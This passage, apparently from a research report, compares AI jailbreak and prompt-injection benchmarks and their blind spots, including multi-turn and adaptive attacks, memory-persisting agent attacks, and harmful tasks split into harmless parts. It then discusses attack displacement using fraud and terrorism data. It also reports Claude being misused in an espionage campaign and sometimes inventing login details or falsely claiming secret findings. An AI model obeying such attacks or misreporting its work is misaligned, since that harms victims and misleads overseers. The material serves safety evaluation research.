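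Averaging could also produce a negative gap. Each model's result averages all eleven techniques, which differed greatly in strength. Role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, and requests wrapped in a structured format 32.8%. Several other categories, including encoded text and direct commands to ignore the rules, scored between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the baseline. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests, and one technique succeeds against it 60% of the time while the other ten succeed 2% of the time. The average under attack is (60 + 10 × 2) ÷ 11 = 7.3%, so the gap is 7.3 − 10 = −2.7 points. But a real attacker could use only the technique that works 60% of the time.

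A test by FAR.AI shows that a negative gap guarantees little. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for FAR.AI's leaderboard. These results do not contradict the MLCommons figures, because the two tests used different requests, attacks and scoring rules. MLCommons averaged over a list of mostly weak techniques, while FAR.AI showed that at least one attack almost always works.

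### The benchmark's stated exclusions

Maple and colleagues list what they left out and say that later versions may cover more. The last column below describes what a test of each attack would require.

| Excluded attack | What the attacker does | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Several messages | Leads up to the harmful request gradually | An attacker who can respond to each reply |
| Other media | Puts the request in an image, or asks for a harmful one | Models and judges that handle images |
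| Agents and tools | Makes the model misuse email, files or a browser | Working tools and a record of the model's actions |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Gets the model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions | Secret instructions and a rule for spotting leaks |
| Training attacks and poisoned data | Plants harmful examples in the training material | Control over how a model is trained |
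| Changes to the model's weights | Alters the stored numbers that determine its behaviour | A copy of the model and the means to alter it |
| Access to internal states | Interferes with the calculations while the model runs | A copy of the model running on the tester's machines |

All seven exclusions are structural, because adding more text prompts would not cover any of them. Excluding changes to the weights matters especially here because all eight models are open-weight, so an attacker can train one to stop refusing and then needs no jailbreak. Such training can be cheap. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of models sold as online services, cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

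The benchmark also omits one kind of harm, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The MLCommons rules allow a model to give this advice if it adds a disclaimer. Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing whether a jailbreak could remove the disclaimer, because somebody who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring warnings.

The benchmark's first release has no results for products with filters attached, although its harness could test them. Maple and colleagues expect such products to resist attacks better than bare models, and to do better still when the underlying model is more resilient, but the benchmark has no data yet on either prediction.

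### FAR.AI's leaderboard and its newer rivals

FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Timm and colleagues tested closed models through the companies' own services, including any filters the companies had added. Maple and colleagues object that the leaderboard covers only weapons and cyberattacks, and omits harms such as hate and self-harm that arise in ordinary products.

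| | MLCommons benchmark | FAR.AI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Eleven kinds, from violent crime to defamation | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks |
| Harmful requests | 264 | 360 |
| Attacks | Eleven techniques | 1,500 combinations of 67 building blocks |
| Form of attack | One text message | One message, which may include images of text, and sometimes a scripted follow-up |
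| Models | Eight open-weight models | Seven closed models from four companies |
| Main result | Average share of unsafe replies | Number and cost of "universal" jailbreaks |

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as biology. Among 1,000 random combinations, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced attacker wrote another 500 combinations, of which 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

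This score avoids the averaging problem, because one reliable jailbreak counts even if hundreds of others fail. But a score of zero can still miss many jailbreaks. The 1,000 random combinations came from more than 100 million, so by the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could still work, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The failure of the 500 expert combinations makes such a high number less likely but does not rule it out.

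The leaderboard does not test agents or use attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks need a resource-intensive search against each model, but can be particularly effective against the most robust ones. Leaving them out therefore matters most at the top of the ranking, where two models share a score of zero.

Some newer public tests go beyond a single message. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, includes multi-turn jailbreaks in the chemical and biological tests of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five evaluations, but it lists malicious tool calls and model theft among the subjects for later versions.

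The index also tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without safety filters, then ranks them together. Artificial Analysis leaves out the filters to simulate what a motivated attacker could use, and an attacker who downloads a model can run it without them. The ranking is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, because it does not show how well the model and filters would work together.

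### Attacks on the service around the model

In all of these jailbreak tests, the attacker sends input to a model to try to get a harmful reply. Other attacks target the service that delivers the model. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of such services in November 2026 and found that existing benchmarks almost exclusively measure whether a model follows its rules. They report no public benchmark for side channels, for cost attacks, or for whether customers get the model they pay for.

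Side channels can expose conversations as well as secret keys. Some chatbots send each token of a reply in a separate encrypted packet, so an eavesdropper can see how long each token is without decrypting anything. Researchers used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of the replies from commercial assistants and to infer the topic of 55%. A jailbreak harness cannot represent this attacker or the harm, because the eavesdropper never sends the model a prompt and the model's reply to its user may be safe.

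A provider may serve an altered version of a model, and the original model's safety score may not apply to it. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of 31 online versions of Meta's Llama models, in which 11 produced measurably different output from the originals. Providers may have honest reasons for such changes, such as compressing a model to save money. But a customer who sees only individual replies cannot tell which version produced them.

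Cost attacks have attracted little research. Only 5 of the 120 studies deal with availability and cost, compared with 53 on whether models keep to their rules, and none of the 50 defences in the survey addresses them. The imbalance may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only a representative sample of the research on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their statement that no public benchmark exists is less convincing for cost attacks than for side channels, since BenchOverflow is arguably one. The threat is well known, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes attacks that run up a victim's bill in its top ten for language models.

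## How much do scores change when excluded attacks are allowed?

Researchers can measure the effect of excluding an attack by building a second test that allows it and comparing the results. Several teams have done this for language models since 2024. Attack success rates usually rise, in one experiment from almost nothing to about half. However, many of the comparisons change several things at once, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

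### From one message to a conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human testers attack defences with reported single-digit attack success rates against automated, single-message attacks. Over several turns, the testers' success rate on HarmBench's requests exceeded 70%. The result cannot show whether using human attackers or allowing several turns mattered more, because both changed at once. It fits a general pattern in which published defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

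In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks in single messages and in conversations. Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems from attack, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. The table gives some of the attack success rates Cisco reported.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations | Change in percentage points |
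|---|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% | Up |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The ranking depends on the test. On single messages, Gemini 3 Pro looked safer than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In conversations, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about nine times as often as attacks on Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest rate of all 15 models. For eight of the models, the success rates on the two tests differed by more than 15 points, with some models doing worse in conversations and others doing worse on single messages.

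If each conversation had begun with a message from the single-message test, extra turns could only have given the attacker more chances. Nova 2 Lite's lower rate therefore suggests that the two tests contain different kinds of attack, and that the changes in the table do not reflect conversation length alone. The conversation test is also smaller, with an average of about 97 conversations per model, compared with 2,006 single messages. Comparisons between models within one test are more reliable, because every model received the same attacks.

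xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can answer directly or reason first. In conversations, attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A leaderboard that tested only one setting could mislead a customer who used the other. Cisco knew of no public benchmark or developer's report that recorded an effect this large.

Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model, and its product offers such protection. The rates do not measure how much it would help. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it.

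A fixed list of attacks can also include conversations. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. The attacker's messages stay the same whatever the model replies. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% of the scripts succeeded on the first try, as measured by Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

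That rate is high partly because Song and colleagues generated many candidate scripts, tried them on several models and kept those that worked. They also compared single messages with six-turn conversations on the five kinds of harm where single messages had done worst, and report a rise of up to 44.8%. Some of that rise could be due to chance, because categories picked for unusually low results tend to score higher when measured again. The single messages also came from a different attack tool, which could also explain some of the rise.

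### An attacker who learns from refusals

The cleanest comparison comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a job such as drafting replies to customers or summarising the reviews of a scientific paper, and the attacker controls one piece of the text the model reads. A program then checks the output for a particular violation, such as recommending a paper that the reviewers had scored too low.

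The attacker is another language model, which gets up to 15 tries. It sees its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests. Jain and colleagues scored the same recordings as if the attacker had been allowed fewer tries, so the rows below differ only in the number of tries allowed.

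| Tries allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for 15 tries, from 8.3% to 19.0%. On either set of figures, a test that stopped after one try would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three models. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth try, so the last row does not show the maximum rates. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.4 up to the tenth try and better by the fifteenth, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

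More tries help even an attacker who learns nothing. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and 15 tries, that comes to 14%, so luck alone could produce a rise as large as the one in the table. MultiBreak's scripts never change, but repeating them raised their success rate against a small DeepSeek model from 26.6% with one try to 77.9% with ten, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

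Jain and colleagues ran a further experiment on three of their scenarios to test whether attackers succeeded by luck or by learning from earlier attempts. Two groups of attackers got 15 tries each, but only one group could see its earlier attempts and the replies. That group won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none, so learning accounted for most of the success in those scenarios. Because the samples are small, the true success rate without seeing earlier attempts could be as high as about 10%.

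Memory also helps the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, and to 14.8% when the attacker also had instructions written for a continuing conversation. A test that resets the model after every attempt can therefore overstate how often an attacker would succeed within one long conversation. But a real attacker can often start a new conversation, and in that case 57.4% is the more relevant figure.

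Replayed attacks, like those Lee and colleagues used in their simulated control room, succeed much less often than attacks adapted to the model being tested. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful message sequences unchanged. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model originally attacked, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models.

The results also depend on the attacker. Attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of contests, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.4. Attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, and Jain and colleagues note that human testers can pursue strategies that these models are trained to avoid. A skilled person might therefore achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

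### Attacks that outlast a session

Some attacks get an agent to save an instruction in one session and obey it in a later one. A test harness that erases the agent's memory between cases cannot detect these attacks. The agent does nothing harmful in the first session and has lost the instruction by the second, so it passes both.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks by leaving the memory in place. "Harness" here means the software that runs an agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. In each of the 328 cases, an attacker's instruction reaches something the agent keeps or passes on, such as its memory, a reusable skill or a file shared with other agents, and the agent later receives a harmless task. The attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised change to a file, and not if it merely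 agrees to do so.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether storage mattered by running 279 of the cases in five versions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 25.8% |
| Nothing carried over to the later task | 2.5% |
| Stored material cleaned before the later task | 1.8% |
| Harmless text in place of the attacker's instruction | 0.4% |
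| No later task | 0.0% |

The second row is closest to what a harness with a reset would measure, and it is about a tenth of the first. This is strong evidence that the reset hides the attack, because the cases, the model and the scoring rule were the same throughout. The 25.8% is less informative about ordinary use, because the agents ran on their most permissive settings, with nobody to approve their actions, and the 328 cases are variations on only 79 designs.

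The same experiments show that a model's own score may be a poor guide to how well an agent built on it resists attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.96% of the time when it ran in Codex CLI and 16.93% of the time in Claude Code. Within Claude Code, the rate ranged from 1.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.26% for MiniMax M2.5. Jain and colleagues found a similar spread in a public competition where teams built different defences around the same open-weight model. Attack success rates against the best and worst defences differed by 26.5 percentage points.

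### Prompt injection through tools

Prompt injection can also work within a single session, and agent benchmarks have tested it for several years. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks heavily cover attacks through users' messages and tools' responses, but largely neglect attacks through messages between agents or through an agent's review of its own work.

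Shahriar and colleagues also found that a model's safety training does not fully carry over when developers turn it into an agent. Some attacks that work on a bare model become more effective once it has tools and memory. An attack's low success rate in a chat test is therefore weak evidence that the same attack will fail against an agent.

Tool attacks also vary in how easily a developer can stop them. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 to none. In another, where the attacker wanted a secret from a previous user's session, they stayed at 18 out of 45. On a benchmark made up mostly of false-authority attacks, the added paragraph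 would have appeared to nearly solve the problem.

### A harmful task in harmless pieces

A harness that resets between cases also misses a harmful task that an attacker splits into harmless-looking requests, because it never evaluates the answers together. Brown and colleagues split fifty dangerous biology questions in this way and also tried ordinary jailbreaks on them. Each attack was limited to twelve messages to GPT-5 per question, so the number of messages does not explain the differences between the attacks.

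| Method of attack | Correct answers from GPT-5 | Correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.3% | 64.7% |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | 13.0% | 86.0% |
| Best single-turn jailbreak | 18.7% | 88.7% |
| Question divided into parts | 50.6% | 82.0% |

A benchmark that allowed conversations but not divided tasks would have missed most of GPT-5's weakness but little of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, because Gemini answered most of the questions even when Brown and colleagues asked them directly. Excluding divided tasks can therefore matter most for the models that refuse most reliably. Even with divided tasks, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts.

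To detect a task split into separate requests, a provider needs a record of what each user has asked across sessions. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can link these requests through a stable account, but attackers may switch accounts. A test of this defence would have to simulate the full usage histories of both attackers and innocent customers and check whether the provider could tell them apart.

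Attackers have used this method against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and the group got into a small number of its targets.

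In this case, capable attackers divided the work across several messages, which single-message benchmarks cannot represent. The case is not enough to estimate how often this method works, because the few break-ins among thirty targets reflect the targets' security as well as Claude's refusals, and Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. Dividing the work was also only part of the deception. The attackers lied about who they were, which a single-message test can include.

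### How tries and judges distort the comparison

Researchers who report that a new attack beats an old one have often given the new attack more tries or a more lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. The new treatment could look better simply because fewer patients have had time to die.

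*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind HarnessSafe, measured how restrictions change the success rates of five published multi-turn attacks. It first ran each attack much as its inventors had, with up to 50 messages and the attack's own judge. It then limited every attack to ten messages, counted only successes that three judges agreed on, or did both. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

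| Attack | Original conditions | Ten messages | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

CoA appeared more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original conditions, but it was less effective when both faced the same restrictions. The shorter limit reduced FITD's success rate only slightly, while the change of judges eliminated nearly all of it, so most of FITD's apparent strength came from a lenient definition of success. Requiring three judges to agree may reject some genuine successes. XTeaming still succeeded on a quarter of the requests under that rule, so lenient scoring doesn't fully account for the danger from conversations.

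Rankings such as the MLCommons grades rely on the judge erring about equally on every model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that this assumption can fail. They collected replies from two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same replies to eight automated judges. For one attack, a researcher also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Six of the judges also gave the two models similar rates. The other two ranked the models in opposite orders, with HarmBench's judge putting Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, and OpenAI's moderation tool putting them at 3.5% and 7.7%.

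HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news. The other judge, the moderation tool, flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 that the researcher considered harmless. Nearly all were refusals, many of which mentioned the bombs or weapons in the request. A model that explained its refusals would score worse under the moderation tool than one that refused in a few words.

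Judges may also be less accurate on conversations than on single messages. A model may refuse the final request after already providing useful information, or answer only part of the question, and judges differ on whether such replies count as harmful. In MultiBreak, Llama Guard marked 83.3% of the small DeepSeek model's replies as harmful on the first try, while GPT-4o-mini marked 26.6%. When Song and colleagues compared a sample of judgments with human ones, Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies. The GPT judge wrongly flagged none of them but matched the human judgments on only 13.4% of all replies, so it must have missed most of the harmful ones. Neither 83.3% nor 26.6% is therefore a reliable estimate of how often the scripts worked.

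Large differences can remain when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues also compared a text attack with one that alters a model's internal calculations. The second was more effective according to all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between models deserves much less trust, especially if it comes from one judge.

### A harmful reply is not a completed harm

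Many judges check whether the model did what the request said, not whether the result could hurt anybody. Wan and colleagues' labelling rules varied by topic. For weapons and hacking, they counted a reply that gave steps even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they required a story that could plausibly deceive somebody, which excluded one about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Of the 76 research papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Readers of those 23 papers cannot easily tell whether a success rate measures compliance with the request or potential harm.

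Programs that check for exact violations avoid some of these disagreements, but they can count events that harm nobody. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a model drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a particular referral code appears in any draft. A reply to the attacker's own ticket is enough, even if no other customer sees the code. That scenario produced 30 of the 108 successes in the main experiment. The checks can also miss violations, such as when a model reveals a secret while refusing to share it. A broader rule that searched the whole output raised the total from 108 to 152. None of these successes involved a real action, because the models had no working tools.

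HarnessSafe comes closer to measuring harm than a jailbreak benchmark does because it counts only actions that an agent has carried out. The two kinds of rate are not directly comparable, and a lower rate on HarnessSafe may reflect a more serious failure. If a model writes a plan to delete a company's files, somebody still has to carry it out, whereas an agent with access to the files may already have deleted them.

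A model can misreport the results of an attack. Anthropic reports that, in the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secret information that was in fact public. A judge that read only Claude's reports to the attackers could have counted those failures as successes.

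## Do attackers move to the routes that are not measured?

Offenders sometimes change their route, target or method when somebody defends the one they were using, which criminologists call displacement. It has happened in several fields, but it is often partial and sometimes does not happen at all. An attack that a test leaves out does little harm if nobody uses it, but critics of leaderboards worry that developers make such attacks more attractive by blocking the ones that the test counts. If attackers switched, scores would improve much faster than safety.

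### An attacker with two routes

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and there are two routes into a system. Route A succeeds 30% of the time and costs 5 per attempt. Route B succeeds 20% of the time and costs 10.

average profit per attempt = success rate × 100 − cost

Route A earns attackers an average profit of 25 per attempt and route B only 10, so they choose A. Suppose a leaderboard tests only route A, and the developer strengthens its defences against A until attempts succeed 1% of the time. Attackers then lose an average of 4 per attempt on A, so they switch to B. The measured success rate has fallen from 30% to 1%, but if victims lose what attackers take before costs, the average loss per attempt has fallen by only a third, from 30 to 20.

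| Success rate of route A | Profit from A | Profit from B | Route chosen | Loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 10 | A | 30 |
| 16% | 11 | 10 | A | 16 |
| 1% | −4 | 10 | B | 20 |

In this table, the best score comes with a higher loss than some worse scores. Attackers stay on route A until its success rate drops below 15%. When the developer cuts the rate from 16% to 1%, the score improves, but the loss per attempt rises from 16 to 20 because attackers switch to a route that they pay more for and that works more often. The share of real attempts that fit the test, *w* in the earlier formula, also drops from 1 to 0, so the score no longer describes any attack that people use.

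These figures assume that attackers make as many attempts as before, which they may not be able to afford. With a budget of 1,000, an attacker could make 200 attempts by route A and expect 60 successes, or 100 attempts by route B and expect 20. Moving from A to B would then reduce the total loss by two thirds. If route B cost 25 per attempt, attackers would lose money on it too, and those who wanted a profit would give up. A defence can therefore be well worth having even if all the remaining attackers switch to another route.

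### What a ranking rewards developers for

Attackers can benefit from route B only if developers leave it open. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why developers might do so. It studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics argue that teachers would then spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and more on the narrow skills being tested.

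A simplified version of the model has two tasks. A worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one, and earns a bonus *b* for each unit of measured effort:

worker's payoff = fixed wage + *b* × *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

*C* is the worker's personal cost of effort, which depends only on the total effort across tasks. For any total, the worker's payoff is highest when all the effort goes into the measured task. The full model also allows for imprecise measurement and for workers who dislike risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure.

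A leaderboard works like the bonus if a high rank brings in customers. Suppose a developer can spend its budget on cutting route A to 1% and leaving B at 20%, or on cutting both routes to 10%. If it defends both, attackers earn 5 per attempt by route A and nothing by B, so they choose A and the average loss is 10, half the loss of 20 from defending A alone. But the leaderboard would show a success rate of 10% for the safer product and 1% for the other.

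The model fits less well when work on one route also protects another. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium points out that some defences against biometric injection are also features of liveness systems. Developers may also have reasons to protect an unmeasured route, such as having to refund victims.

Payment card testing may have encouraged a weak design. Chip cards rely on the cash machine or shop terminal to produce an unpredictable number for each transaction. In *Chip and Skim*, Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012) found several cash machines that produced predictable numbers, which weakened the protection against fraud. The official conformance test required only that the numbers in four consecutive transactions differ. A counter always passes this test, but a random number generator could repeat a number and fail. Bond and colleagues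 infer that a rational developer who was short of time would probably choose the counter. The chance of a repeat is only about one in 700 million, so convenience seems a likelier motive than fear of failing, but in either case the test gave developers no reason to make the numbers unpredictable.

### Did better liveness checks push fraud towards injection?

Several biometrics specialists think so. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* reports that the analyst Alan Goode described the rise of injection attacks as partly a response to effective liveness checks. According to Carta, good liveness software easily detects a screen held up to the camera, so an attacker with a fake video does better to insert it into the data stream, which also preserves the picture quality. Allgrove adds that injection is slightly harder to set up but easier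 to repeat on a large scale.

All three have a commercial interest in the subject. Goode's company publishes a market report on injection defences with Biometric Update, and Carta and Allgrove work for laboratories that sell injection tests. Laboratory staff are well placed to know which attacks work, but that knowledge doesn't show what criminals were doing before liveness checks improved.

The growth figures come mainly from vendors. iProov, which sells face verification, reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024. Jumio, another vendor, reported an 88% rise in 2025. A vendor can count only the attacks it detects on its own customers. A vendor whose sign-ups tripled and whose software went from catching a quarter of injection attacks to catching half would report a 500% increase, even if attacks made up the same share of sign-ups as before.

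Comparing two kinds of attack within one company is more informative, because new customers should affect both counts. iProov's chief executive said in October 2022 that injection attacks were six times as frequent as presentation attacks, and the company's next report put the ratio at five, according to Biometric Update's *BioID shares PAD research amid increase in digital injection attacks*. Injection was already far more common in iProov's data, and its lead did not appear to grow over those few months. However, the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) still referred to the "dominance of presentation attacks", while forecasting that injection would grow. Because the sources disagree about which attack is more common, it is hard to establish a shift from one to the other.

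Cheaper tools could have increased injection attacks even if liveness checks had not improved. In the two-route example, attackers would switch to route B if better tools raised its success rate from 20% to 40%, even if route A got no harder. The World Economic Forum reviewed eight camera-injection tools discussed or advertised online in 2024 and 2025. Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Allgrove mentions an online community of 45,000 users that shares information about such attacks.

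Many of the tools have limited capabilities. The World Economic Forum also examined 17 face-swapping programs, mostly made for entertainment, and identified only five that could swap faces in real time. Three of those could feed the result into a live check. The Forum relied on the programs' public documentation for this and did not test them. Most of the injection tools struggled to keep up with unexpected instructions, such as a request to blink. The Forum forecasts that injection will increase as more services adopt "active" liveness checks, which give users such instructions, but these checks may also make injection harder.

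Remote sign-up has grown too, which gives every kind of attack more opportunities. Carta says that EU rules on money laundering and digital identity sped up its use, and the Covid pandemic moved more services online. A rise in injection attacks therefore doesn't show that attackers abandoned another method. The evidence for displacement would be stronger if presentation attacks had fallen at the companies that improved their liveness checks, and injection attacks had risen there soon afterwards. The vendors do not break down their growth figures this way.

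### Card fraud after the chip

Payment cards offer better evidence because banks have recorded losses by type of fraud for many years. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2005 to stop criminals from copying the magnetic strip and using stolen cards. According to Bond and colleagues, criminals moved to payments by internet, phone and post, which the chip did not protect. They also copied the magnetic strips that the new cards still carried, and used the copies in machines that accepted them, including cash machines in the United States. Customers now typed their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines, which gave criminals more chances to steal them. Counterfeit fraud rose soon after the banks finished introducing the cards.

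It fell later as fewer machines accepted magnetic strips. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, gives losses on UK cards for the last decade.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Losses from remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Cases of remote purchase fraud | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
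| Average loss per remote case | £300 | £132 |

A test that covered only counterfeit cards would show an 87% improvement over the decade, while losses from remote purchase fraud, which were 90 times as large in 2025, barely improved. But the growth of online shopping would have increased remote fraud anyway, and much of the switch to it happened before 2016. The last row also suggests that the new route is not always as profitable for displaced criminals. UK Finance says that extra authentication, such as one-time passcodes, has reduced the average loss, although criminals get past it by tricking customers into revealing the codes.

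Fraud rates can distinguish attackers' move to remote payments from the growth of online shopping. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) divides the value of remote fraud by the value of all remote payments. Earlier studies had found that this rate rose significantly in many countries right after they adopted chip cards. Australia and France later lowered it with stronger authentication and better monitoring, so the attackers' advantage on the new route was not permanent.

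The United States had no such surge when it began to adopt chip cards in 2015. Remote fraud on debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose by 2.6 cents per $100 spent between 2013 and 2015, from 14.3 cents to 16.9 cents. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

Hayashi suggests two reasons, both of which fit the two-route example. First, American criminals had less need to switch, because the old route was still open: they could use the magnetic strip, and many payments needed no PIN. In a companion briefing, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that counterfeit fraud on the same networks cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021, compared with about 0.1 cents in Australia and France. Second, the alternative route was harder, because American companies had adopted several defences against remote fraud before 2015.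 The data are not enough to determine how much each reason contributed.

British bank transfers may be going through a similar change. In redirection scams, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money to the wrong account, for instance by posing as the customer's solicitor. Banks now check the payee's name and display warnings, and redirection scams fell from over half of transfer-scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Over the last year, losses rose by 35% to a record £437 million from scams in which the customer intends to pay the recipient but is deceived about the purpose, such as a fake investment. A name check does not stop these scams, because the name matches the one the customer expects. UK Finance cautions that some of these losses come from older frauds, since victims of investment and romance scams may take years to report them. It doubts that these delays explain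 the whole rise.

### Hijackings and age checks

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of terrorism. They used quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate whether the counts shifted when a new security measure began. In their statistical model, past attacks of each kind could help to predict the others.

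Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. Stronger embassy defences reduced hostage sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that economise on scarce resources and switch to similar methods when one starts to require more of them.

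The study is stronger evidence than a vendor's growth figure because it follows several kinds of attack before and after changes with known dates. But it has no comparison case without metal detectors, so other events of the 1970s may have affected the results. Metal detectors also reduced attacks that Enders and Sandler class as diplomatic incidents, so not every effect was displacement.

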